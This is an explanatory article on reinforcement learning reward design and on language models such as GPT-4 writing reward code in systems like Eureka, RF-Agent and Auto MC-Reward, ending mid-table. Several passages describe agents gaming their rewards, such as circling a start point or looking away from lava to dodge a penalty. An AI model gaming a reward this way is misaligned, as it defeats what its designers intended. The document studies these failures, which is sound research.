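# Reward functions written by language models: matching human intent and capturing the detail of a task

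## How reinforcement learning uses rewards, and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function. Traditionally a person writes this function, and the quality of the trained program depends heavily on how well it is written. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write reward functions from a plain description of the task.

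### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function gives the agent a number. In a board game, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. For a robot arm, the state includes the positions and speeds of the joints, and an action sets the acceleration of each joint. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action.

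Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Small changes in the discount factor γ matter more than they seem to. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a driving program that acts every tenth of a second. With γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead keeps a tenth of its value and one 46 seconds ahead keeps a hundredth, so anything a minute away hardly counts. The discount factor can also change which policy is best. If one route gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 2 a step later, the slower route is better only when γ is above 0.5.

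### Sparse and dense rewards

An agent might have to find its way through a maze with ten junctions. At each junction, one turning leads onward and the other leads to a dead end, which finishes the attempt. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. This reward is called sparse because it comes only for a rare event, here finishing the task.

An untrained agent chooses at random at each of the ten junctions, so it reaches the exit with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about once in 1,024 attempts. Until it does, every attempt returns 0, so the agent has no evidence that one turn is better than another. After 1,024 attempts, there is a 37% chance that it has never reached the exit. With twenty junctions, the chance of success on each attempt falls to about one in a million. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists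 sparse rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

If the agent also receives 0.1 for every correct turning, it gets useful information at the first junction in half of its attempts. If it repeats any turning that has earned a reward and guesses elsewhere, it makes on average one mistake per junction before finding the right way. Each mistake ends an attempt, so on average the agent fails ten times and reaches the exit on its eleventh attempt. A reward like this one, which signals progress at most steps, is called dense. Adding dense rewards to a sparse one to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

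The bonus does no harm in this maze because a wrong turning ends the attempt. If wrong turnings led back to the previous junction instead, the agent could take one, repeat the correct turning and collect another 0.1. Ten such loops would give as much reward as the exit, and the agent could keep looping for more.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

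Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Researchers at DeepMind, who call it specification gaming, attribute it to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The bicycle example fits this explanation, because the algorithm found a very good solution to the problem it was given.

A reward function can also rank outcomes wrongly without any loop. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021), a review of published reward functions for self-driving cars, compares a car that makes good progress and then crashes with a car that never leaves its parking space. If a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing, the crashed car ends with 3 and the parked car with 0, though people would rank the parked car higher. Nine of the reviewed functions could be tested with this comparison,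 and seven of those gave the crashed car the higher return.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that cannot create such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising that state is. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

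γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a more promising state usually pays, and moving back costs. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up like this:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the final state has potential zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

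In the maze, suppose the potential is a tenth of the number of junctions passed, but zero at the exit and at every dead end, and there is no discounting. An agent that takes three correct turnings and then a wrong one gains 0.1 three times and loses 0.3 at the dead end, so its total is 0, as it was before shaping. An agent that gets out gains 0.1 nine times and loses 0.9 on the last step, which leaves the reward of 1 for reaching the exit. Going back a junction loses 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by looping. The first correct turning still brings an immediate reward, which is enough to guide the agent.

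The same result holds for individual actions. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) points out that the offset depends only on the state, so it shifts the values of all available actions equally and the best action remains the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

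The guarantee has conditions:

- Attempts must end in states with zero potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this includes attempts that a time limit cuts short. A dead end that kept a potential of 2 would pay better than the exit. The method in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves such potentials in place on purpose, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.
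- Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state.
- The classical theorem, as Bahrpeyma states it, covers a potential that stays fixed during training. Later work extended the result to potentials that change.
- The proof concerns agents that store a separate estimate for each state. Knox remarks that people often overlook this, and modern agents mostly use neural networks.

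The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko tested an agent on a 25-by-25 grid with what should be the best possible potential, the true value of each state. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. The scale of the potential also affects learning. If the maze potential rose by 1 per junction instead of 0.1, the last correct turning would earn a reward of 1 − 9 = −8, and an agent with initial estimates of zero would at first learn to avoid it.

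Few people seem to use safe forms of reward shaping where they might help. Knox and his co-authors examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards in detail, and none used a recognised safe form. Even a perfectly shaped reward keeps the original's ranking of outcomes, so if the original ranks a crash above a parked car, the shaped version does too.

### The reward design problem

If the reward that trains an agent well can differ from the score people care about, then choosing it is a search problem in its own right. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set it out formally. Take a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions and a task metric F, which they call fitness. Train the agent on a candidate R, let it act, and score its behaviour with F. The optimal reward is the R whose agent gets the highest expected F:

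R* = argmax over R of E[F(behaviour of the agent trained on R)]

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, took over this definition for a system in which a language model writes R as code.

R should sometimes differ from F because real agents have limited time and learn imperfectly. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated animal on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. A closed box holds food, but the food escapes unless the animal eats it on the step right after opening the box. F is the amount of food eaten. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did in that time could raise F.

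The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a high reward for having eaten, but it also penalized a hungry animal slightly less when a box came open (−0.01 instead of the usual −0.05). So the animal "played" with the boxes while they were empty, learned where they were and how to open them, and was ready when the food appeared. Over a lifetime it ate more than an animal whose reward depended only on eating.

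What people want, the metric F and the reward R are three different things. Suppose a company wants a self-driving car that gets passengers to their destination safely and comfortably. Its engineers measure F, the share of test drives that arrive without a collision. To train the car, they use a reward R that gives points for progress and deducts points for collisions. If R encourages reckless driving, the engineers can find out because F drops. But if the car always arrives safely and brakes so hard that its passengers feel sick, F stays at its maximum. Searching for a better R won't fix the braking, because F doesn't measure comfort and someone has to notice that the passengers feel sick.

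Both F and R are proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* argues that a proxy must meet strict standards before it is safe to optimise.

### Trial and error in practice

People often refine R by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% had refined it this way.

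Ma and colleagues also cite the same survey as showing that 89% of respondents call their own rewards sub-optimal. The published answers are to a slightly different question, whether respondents had seen sub-optimal behaviour after training, and they give a slightly lower figure. Four of the 24 said no, so at most 83% had seen it. Seven had caught their agent using a loophole in the reward and had rewritten the reward to close it.

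Trial and error can also produce a reward that works with one learning algorithm and fails with others, because the designer usually tests every version with the same algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but does badly on new data. They tested for it in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. Each attempt lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

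They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. Then they changed one setting, either the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates), and ranked all the reward functions again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 repeat runs, its average score was somewhere between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 with 0.99.

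Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Among 107 reward functions tested with four algorithms, the best one differed between the two algorithms in five of the six possible pairs. One reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN but 107 with A2C, which effectively never learned the task.

The same researchers then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could in this world. Of the 22 participants whose results allowed the comparison, 15 (68%) submitted a reward that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much worse than another they had already tried and dropped. The share is 46% by a measure that averages over three algorithms.

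A more basic error was also common. When food and water were in opposite corners, 53% of the submitted rewards had a best policy that failed the task. Most participants ranked the four situations by how good each seemed and gave little thought to how rewards add up over time. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. An agent standing at the water collects 0.3 on step after step, while a walk to the food risks a run of −1s, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat.

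The percentages may not apply to professional robotics, because they come from one toy world and most of the participants were students. But the task was far simpler than most real ones. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, so shaping was unnecessary, yet 97% of the participants shaped their rewards.

### What a language model can supply

A language model can take over the designer's work in several ways. It can score a description of what the agent did. It can choose the better outcome from each pair, after which a separate model learns a reward function from those preferences. It can fill in a template by choosing the settings and weights for reward terms that a person has already programmed. Or it can write the reward function from scratch as code, using any quantity the simulator makes available.

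Free-form code gives the model the most freedom, but the model can then make the same mistakes that Booth's participants made. If the model also revises its code after each training run, it too is using trial and error, though much faster, and its rewards can overfit to the algorithm used to test them.

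## Simulated robots: searching for reward code with Eureka

Eureka, which researchers at Nvidia and three universities released in 2023, automates the trial and error of reward design. A language model writes reward functions as code, a simulator trains a policy on each one, and the model revises the best of them based on the training results. Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 simulated robot tasks, and on most of them its rewards did at least as well as rewards written by experts. The search relies throughout on a task metric that a person supplies.

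### How the search works

The prompt includes a short description of each task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and source code from that task's simulator. The code shows the model what quantities it can use, such as positions, speeds and joint angles. A script trims the code to the part that computes the agent's observations, so the model doesn't see any existing reward. The prompt also has general instructions to write a Python function that returns the total reward and lists each component under its own name. It contains no template and no example of a good reward.

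One round then has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently, all from the same prompt.
2. The simulator trains a new policy on every program that runs without crashing.
3. The task metric scores each policy, and the program with the highest score wins the round.
4. Eureka adds the winning program to the next prompt, with a record of how its components and the metric changed during training.

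Writing 16 programs at once makes it likely that at least one will run, even if many have bugs. If each program had an 80% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.028). On every task, at least one program in the first round worked.

Each run has five rounds of 16 reward programs. Eureka does five separate runs per task and keeps the best reward from all of them, so it can write up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 reward programs per task, or 11,600 for all 29 tasks, and train almost as many policies. Each run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so the search for one task takes under five days if the runs go one after another. This is practical only because the simulator, Isaac Gym, trains policies up to a thousand times faster than older simulators.

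*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes later attempts to reduce this training. One system starts each new policy from a blend of the previous best policy and random values, so the new policy doesn't have to learn everything again.

### What the model reads between rounds

A record of the separate reward components is more useful for deciding what to change in the reward than a metric score, which only measures how well a policy did. In one run on the humanoid, a two-legged robot that should run as fast as possible, the winning program of the second round had two components, e^speed and e^height, where height is the torso's height. During training, the speed component rose from about 1 to 204, while the height component stayed close to 3.3.

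The prompt includes advice on reading such records. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. It should rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes, and shrink one that is far larger than the others. Here GPT-4 responded by dividing speed by 5 and height by 10 inside the exponentials and adding a penalty for using energy. At the values reached late in training, an extra unit of speed had added about 60 times as much reward as an extra unit of height. The change reduced that ratio to about 5. The metric rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

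To measure how much this reflection step contributes, Ma and colleagues ran Eureka without the component records, leaving only the metric scores. The average normalised score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and the loss was larger for robots with many joints. They also compared two rounds of 16 programs with a single round of 32, which allows no revision. The two rounds did better, so the gain comes partly from revision.

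Each prompt in Eureka contains only the previous round's best program and its record, so after a bad round the next one starts from a worse program. Eureka still returns the best program from all rounds at the end.

### When a component doesn't do what its name says

Ma and colleagues illustrate the revisions with code for the Shadow Hand, a robot hand with five fingers, which has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version of the reward is, in effect,

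e^(−20 × orientation error) + distance from the object to the nearest fingertip.

The reward function adds the distance between the fingers and the object, so the hand gets more reward for keeping its fingers away. A later version replaces the distance with e^(−10 × distance), which is 1 at contact and 0.37 at a distance of 0.1. The paper labels this edit as a change of functional form, but it also reverses the component's effect, so the hand now gets more reward for moving its fingers closer.

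The later version also has a new component called "angular velocity penalty", which the program multiplies by 0.2 and subtracts. It is zero up to a speed of 0.5. Above that, it is

e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)).

| Speed of rotation | Penalty | Deducted from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

A penalty on speed should grow as the object turns faster. This one jumps to almost 1 just above the threshold and then shrinks as the speed increases, so very fast spinning gets almost no penalty.

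The same mistake appears in a log from an actual run. The best program from the first round rewarded only orientation, and the hand reached 9.29 targets in a row. GPT-4 then added an angular velocity penalty of the same inverted form, with a threshold of 5 and a steeper fall. The score rose to 10.43.

A faulty program could do this well because the orientation component had already produced most of the score on its own, and the penalty rarely affects the total, since it is close to zero except at speeds between 5 and about 5.5. The penalty may even have worked as intended for a hand that turns the object slowly. Speeding up past 5 lowers the reward at first, and a policy that slows down in response never reaches the higher speeds where the penalty is close to zero again.

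Luck is another possible explanation. Eureka trains only one policy on each candidate, then picks the highest-scoring of up to 16 candidates. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five policies per reward on this task, and the standard deviation was usually about 1, roughly the size of the improvement.

A different hand reward in the paper's appendix looks even more broken, yet works for a reason that its own comments miss. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs leaves the orientation unchanged. Multiply the object's numbers by the target's and add up the results, and the sum d is 1 or −1 when the orientations match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. The program's orientation component is

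e^(−0.5 × min(d, 1 − d)).

This gives 1 both for a match with d = 1 and for an object half a turn away. The agent can still reach the target by following the increase in reward in either direction, because the reward rises towards d = 1 when d is above 0.5 and towards d = −1 when d is below 0.5, and both are matches. The code includes an incorrect comment that the line keeps the value between 0 and 1.

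This reward did better than the expert one, and the two had a correlation of −0.26. Ma and colleagues present it as an example of a counterintuitive design principle. It could just as well be a sign error that happened to work. The search would have kept it either way, because Eureka compares trained policies by their metric scores and never tests whether a component does what its name describes. A harmless mistake can therefore survive every round, and it might become harmful under another learning algorithm, much like the overfitted rewards that Booth and colleagues found.

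### The comparison with expert rewards

The 29 tasks involve ten types of robot. Nine of the tasks come with Isaac Gym and include balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a quadcopter and opening a cabinet. The other 20, from a benchmark called Dexterity, use a pair of Shadow Hands for jobs such as passing an object, opening a bottle or pouring from a kettle. The expert rewards also come from these benchmarks and were written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

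For every reward, policies were trained with the same algorithm, PPO, and the same settings. Each final reward was used in five training runs, and each run was scored by the best of its ten checkpoints. The settings had been tuned to make the human rewards work well, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could try up to 400 programs per task and select among them with the same metric used in the final comparison.

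Eureka did at least as well as the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%. The abstract reports that Eureka outperforms the experts on 83% of the tasks, but that figure includes ties.

The average gain of 52% uses a normalised score:

(Eureka's score − sparse score) / |human score − sparse score|

The sparse score comes from training directly on the task metric. A result of 0 means a reward did no better than that, and 1 means it did as well as the expert reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's result to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few results were extreme. One reward scored 11.98 on the cabinet task. The expert reward was hardly better than the sparse one on that task, so the formula divides by a small number and a modest difference produces a large score.

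Some of the expert rewards were weak in absolute terms. An agent trained with the one for pouring from a kettle succeeded 11% of the time. That reward function rewarded moving the spout to the bucket only when both hands were close to their handles, and during training the left hand was usually too far away. Ma and colleagues gave it to Eureka as a starting point, and after one round of revision the success rate was 91%. Among other changes, the revision raised the maximum reward for bringing the spout to the bucket from 0.5 to 5. On every task where they tried starting from the expert reward, the result beat both the expert reward and Eureka's usual search. They suggest that human designers generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

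Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues measured this by computing both rewards for the situations that arose while a policy was being trained on the Eureka reward. The weak correlation is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't copying the published rewards from memory. It is weaker evidence of new design ideas, since reversing the sign of a formula would also lower the correlation.

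Eureka also helped make the Shadow Hand spin a pen around its fingers, a task that had no expert reward to compare against. Ma and colleagues used a curriculum, in which the agent learns an easier task before a harder one. Eureka first found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and a policy learned to do so. The researchers then continued training the policy with the same reward on a fixed series of orientations that make up a spin. The policy learned to spin the pen many times in a row. Without the second stage, it could not complete one spin, and neither could a policy trained on the spinning task from the start.

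### What the metric leaves out

For the humanoid, the task metric is the distance it moves forward at each step, so the metric does not penalize an ugly or unstable gait. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric "may not fully align with human intent". They also note that some goals, such as running in a stable gait, are hard to express as a formula.

Their answer was to replace the automatic record with comments from a person. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, someone watched the trained humanoid, and then described the problem in everyday language:

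- The first reward paid for speed and penalised falling. The humanoid moved by jumping forward from a squat, and the person asked for running.
- GPT-4 added rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright. The legs now alternated, but the torso was so low that the person compared it to a duck walk.
- After a penalty for a low torso, the robot hopped on one foot.
- GPT-4 then added a penalty for using the legs unequally, but dropped the one for a low torso. The person noticed and asked for it back.

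Ma and colleagues showed two videos in random order to 20 students who were not involved in the project, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the humanoid from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower and would have ranked lower on the task metric alone.

The study is small and covers one behaviour, but it shows that a person can correct a visible flaw that the metric doesn't measure. Mistakes in the code can still go uncorrected. One component in this series is supposed to penalise having both feet off the ground, but it reads positions 54 and 55 in the list of observations. In the observation code that the paper prints for this robot, those positions hold the forces at two joints, and the force sensor readings start at position 75. The program also sums its count over all the simulated copies of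 the robot, so every copy gets the same deduction whether it jumps or not. This component stayed in the reward through every later revision, and the improvement in the gait probably came from the other components.

### Better ways to search

Several later systems keep Eureka's basic loop and change how the search uses what it has learned. RF-Agent stores every reward function in a tree, where each branch records how one function developed out of another. It then chooses which function to develop next with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Starting at the top, the search repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

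(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ × (√(2 log(N_parent + 1)/N_child) + σ(v)).

Q reflects the metric scores of a function and its descendants. N counts visits, so the square root is large for functions the search has rarely visited. The last term, σ(v), is the language model's scaled estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. This estimate helps early on, when most metric scores may be close to zero. The weight λ shrinks over time, moving the search from exploring to refining.

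After choosing a function, RF-Agent prompts the model to make a particular kind of change. The model may have to alter the structure, adjust the weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards, reason about the history of the branch, or write a function unlike the others in the tree.

Gao and colleagues compared the systems on seven Isaac Gym tasks with 80 reward functions each, as many as in one Eureka run instead of five. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent had an average normalised score of 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent scored 1.70 and Eureka 0.63.

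Scores on each task have no upper limit, so the cabinet task again has a large influence on these averages. Without it, the averages recalculated from the published scores are 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka with GPT-4o, and 1.25 and 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini. RF-Agent still scores higher, but its advantage is much smaller with GPT-4o, the better language model. It needs the same human-supplied metric as Eureka and as many training runs.

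When Eureka rewrites a program, it can lose a part that worked, as happened with the humanoid's torso penalty. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a pool of named components instead of whole reward functions, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of some of them. The weights combine the language model's judgement with each component's correlation with the task metric during training. If every new version of the pool scores well below the best result so far, the system goes back to the previous pool.

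On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF had an average success rate of 70.8%, compared with 66.4% for Eureka. MLREF had the best result on only two tasks, while Eureka had the best on five. MLREF's average was higher largely because it did much better at lifting a pot and stacking blocks.

In the other result, MLREF scored 25.2% higher than RF-Agent on seven tasks that Liu and colleagues group as locomotion, although three of them use a hand or an arm. MLREF had the highest score on four of the seven. It succeeded almost every time on the cabinet task, which gave it a normalised score of more than 13. Without that task, the average scores are 1.64 for Eureka, 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent. So apart from opening the cabinet, there is little sign that either newer search beats Eureka on these tasks when all three use DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 language model.

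The choice of language model made a larger difference. When Liu and colleagues ran MLREF with GPT-4o instead, the success rate for opening a bottle fell from 98.7% to 4.1%. Across the three tasks tested this way, average performance fell to 41% of the full system's, compared with 73% when they removed the pool and 53% when they removed reflection.

MLREF still needs a task metric, which it uses for the weights as well as for selecting rewards. *R²E* (2026), one of the newer variants of the search, gives the language model several specialised roles that work in parallel, whereas Eureka samples every program in the same way.

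### Searching without a human metric

Some tasks have no suitable metric. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a paper about a racing game, points out that designing a metric may be no easier than designing the reward itself. In its system, a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, compares the trained policies and chooses the best.

*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a vision-language model, but to criticise the behaviour in words, much as the person did with the humanoid. Before any reward is written, GPT-4o lays out the task as a graph, in which the nodes are stages, such as "button unpressed", and the links are the actions that lead from one stage to the next. Ordinary motion planning handles the simple steps, and reinforcement learning those with complicated physical contact. After training, Gemini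 1.5 Pro watches videos of the robot, describes what went wrong and suggests changes to the reward.

On ten household tasks, such as flushing a toilet or taking an item out of a safe, the average success rate rose to 74.5%, from 42.25% with the rewards that a language model had written in an earlier system, RoboGen. Yao and colleagues did not test Eureka, so the size of any gain over it is unknown.

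One task, loading a dish into a dishwasher, stayed at 10%. The simulator often placed the furniture so that the door couldn't open fully, which no reward could fix. On another benchmark, performance at opening a drawer got worse late in training, and the researchers suspect the vision model misread the videos.

This method needs no numerical metric from a person during the search, and the language model also writes the conditions for success. An expert still has to describe the task and give some guidance on the graph. The search now depends on a model's judgement of video instead of a person's metric, and that judgement can be wrong.

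*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a small Eureka-style search as a baseline, with GPT-6 Astra, the newest language model in these studies. The AI agent first builds the simulated task and its evaluator, which serves as the task metric. Both then stay fixed while the agent revises the reward over two rounds of two programs.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, directly tested how well a search works when the model writes its own metric. Their system, LEARN-Opt, gets a plain description of the robot and the goal, without any simulator code. A language model decides what counts as good performance, defines a metric for it, and writes a program that ranks the candidate reward functions by that metric. It does this three times, and the three resulting programs vote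 on the winner of each round.

The two researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. They then scored the final rewards with their own metrics, using random seeds (starting conditions for training) that the search had not seen:

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average |
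|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Four-legged "ant": speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| Cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

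LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three of the five tasks, but most of the differences are within the statistical uncertainty. Its clearest advantage was on the cabinet task. Cardenoso and Caarls concluded that Eureka failed there because the simulator code in the prompt lacked information relevant to the stated goal, which a written description could supply.

On every task, though, the average run of each system did worse than the original human-written reward that comes with the simulator. Someone who runs either search once with this small model should therefore expect a worse reward.

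When LEARN-Opt used a human metric in place of its own, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the results varied much less between runs. The best-run columns also depend on human metrics, because the researchers used them to pick the best of the ten runs. A user with no metric would have to choose some other way, such as by watching the robots.

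## Minecraft: rewriting reward code after each failure

In the game Minecraft, players dig up blocks in a randomly generated world and turn them into tools and buildings. One standard test for a learning agent is to start with nothing and find a diamond. The task metric is whether the agent has a diamond. An untrained agent almost never finds one, so the metric is zero for every policy and can't help anyone choose between reward functions.

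Getting a diamond takes a long chain of steps. The agent has to collect wood, build a crafting table and make a wooden pickaxe, which lets it mine stone. A stone pickaxe lets it mine iron ore, and only an iron pickaxe or better can mine diamonds, which lie deep underground, often near lava. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) describes a competition version in which an attempt ends after 18,000 frames (15 minutes), or earlier if the agent dies.

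The chance of success falls steeply along this chain. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) compares five agents after about 10 million steps of experience, with attempts lasting up to 30 minutes. All five collected a log in more than 70% of attempts. The best made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of attempts, and none found a diamond.

Large language models that play the game themselves now do much better. In *EviCraft* (2026), where the models had to rely on what they could perceive, the lighter "Flash" models reached a diamond in 32–40% of runs and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 72%. In October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* reported that the agents had beaten the whole game. In the systems below, a language model instead writes the reward, and a separate policy learns to play.

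### Designer, critic and analyser

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, divided reward design between three components, each of which is a language model with its own instructions:

- The Reward Designer reads a description of the task and of the information the game supplies, and writes the reward as a Python function.
- The Reward Critic checks the code before training for syntax errors and contradictions.
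- The Trajectory Analyzer reads records of failed attempts, suggests why they failed and proposes changes for the Designer's next version.

Eureka picks the best of 16 reward programs by their metric scores, which doesn't work if all 16 score zero. A language model can use a record of an agent dying in lava to revise the reward even when no attempt has succeeded.

The Analyzer gets only the last 32 steps of a failed attempt. If each step is one frame at Minecraft's usual 20 per second, those steps cover 1.6 seconds. That is long enough to show an agent walking into lava, but too short to show that it spent the previous ten minutes searching the wrong area.

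The Designer selects what to reward, but the amounts are fixed at plus or minus 1 for final events and plus or minus 0.1 for progress. This prevents the kind of imbalance that Eureka had to correct in its humanoid reward.

### Four steps in the search for diamonds

The recorded revisions for the underground search show how one fix led to the next problem.

An early reward function rewarded the agent for exploring, on the assumption that an agent that keeps moving keeps reaching new places. Instead, the agent moved back and forth over the same ground and still collected the exploration reward, much like the bicycle that circled its starting point.

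Lava kills the agent, so the Designer also added a penalty for having lava in view. The penalty treats seeing lava as a measure of danger, but the agent controls the camera, so it can avoid the penalty either by keeping away from lava or by looking somewhere else.

The agent learned to look up or down so that the lava was out of view. That may be more dangerous than having no penalty at all, because an agent looking at the ceiling can't see where it is about to step. It is also less likely to notice a diamond.

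The next version limited the viewing angle, which assumes that an agent looking roughly straight ahead will see any lava that threatens it. But lava can be behind the agent or hidden by a block, and turning sideways could still remove it from view. The reward still depended on what was in the picture. A penalty for being close to lava, visible or not, would remove the incentive to look away, but the reward code would then need the positions of hidden blocks.

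The Critic is not designed to catch mistakes like these. Its instructions tell it not to check the task description, so it can pass code that runs perfectly but measures the wrong thing. One printed reward function, meant to make the agent approach a cow, rewards any movement, including movement away from the cow. In a printed transcript, the Critic passes code that swaps the two weights, so that progress counts for 1 and final events for 0.1.

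The system's agent still obtained a diamond in 36.5% of attempts. Li and colleagues also tested the system on finding trees and animals on open plains, where both are scarce, and report that the generated rewards improved the success rate and the speed of learning. The diamond result is close to that of the Flash models in *EviCraft*, but the controls and time limits differ too much for a direct comparison.

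### When progress pays better than success

Fixing the weights at 1 and 0.1 makes a single success worth ten times as much as a single step of progress, but the rewards for progress can still add up to more than the reward for success over a whole attempt.

Take a discount factor of 0.99, and suppose that an agent can earn 0.1 on every step for as long as it likes, perhaps by walking back and forth. The discount factor happens to be the one that Li and colleagues used, but the endless attempt and the steady bonus are only an illustration, not their settings. Collecting the bonus forever is worth

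0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

A second agent makes progress for 20 steps and then finds the diamond, which ends the attempt. Its return is

0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99²⁰ × 1 ≈ 1.82 + 0.82 = 2.64.

So the best policy is to never pick up the diamond. This can hold even when the attempt has a step limit, because after 31 steps an agent that only collects bonuses has earned more reward than one that picks up the diamond.

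The final reward would have to be more than 10 to outweigh an endless stream of bonuses. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 would cut the value of the stream to 1, the same as the diamond. But a diamond 20 steps away would then be worth only 0.12 to the agent, and diamonds are usually much further away.

Potential-based shaping removes the incentive. Let the potential Φ rise by 0.1 with each step of progress, up to a maximum of 2, and fall to zero when the agent has the diamond. The bonus for each move is then 0.99 times the new potential minus the old one:

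| Move | Bonus |
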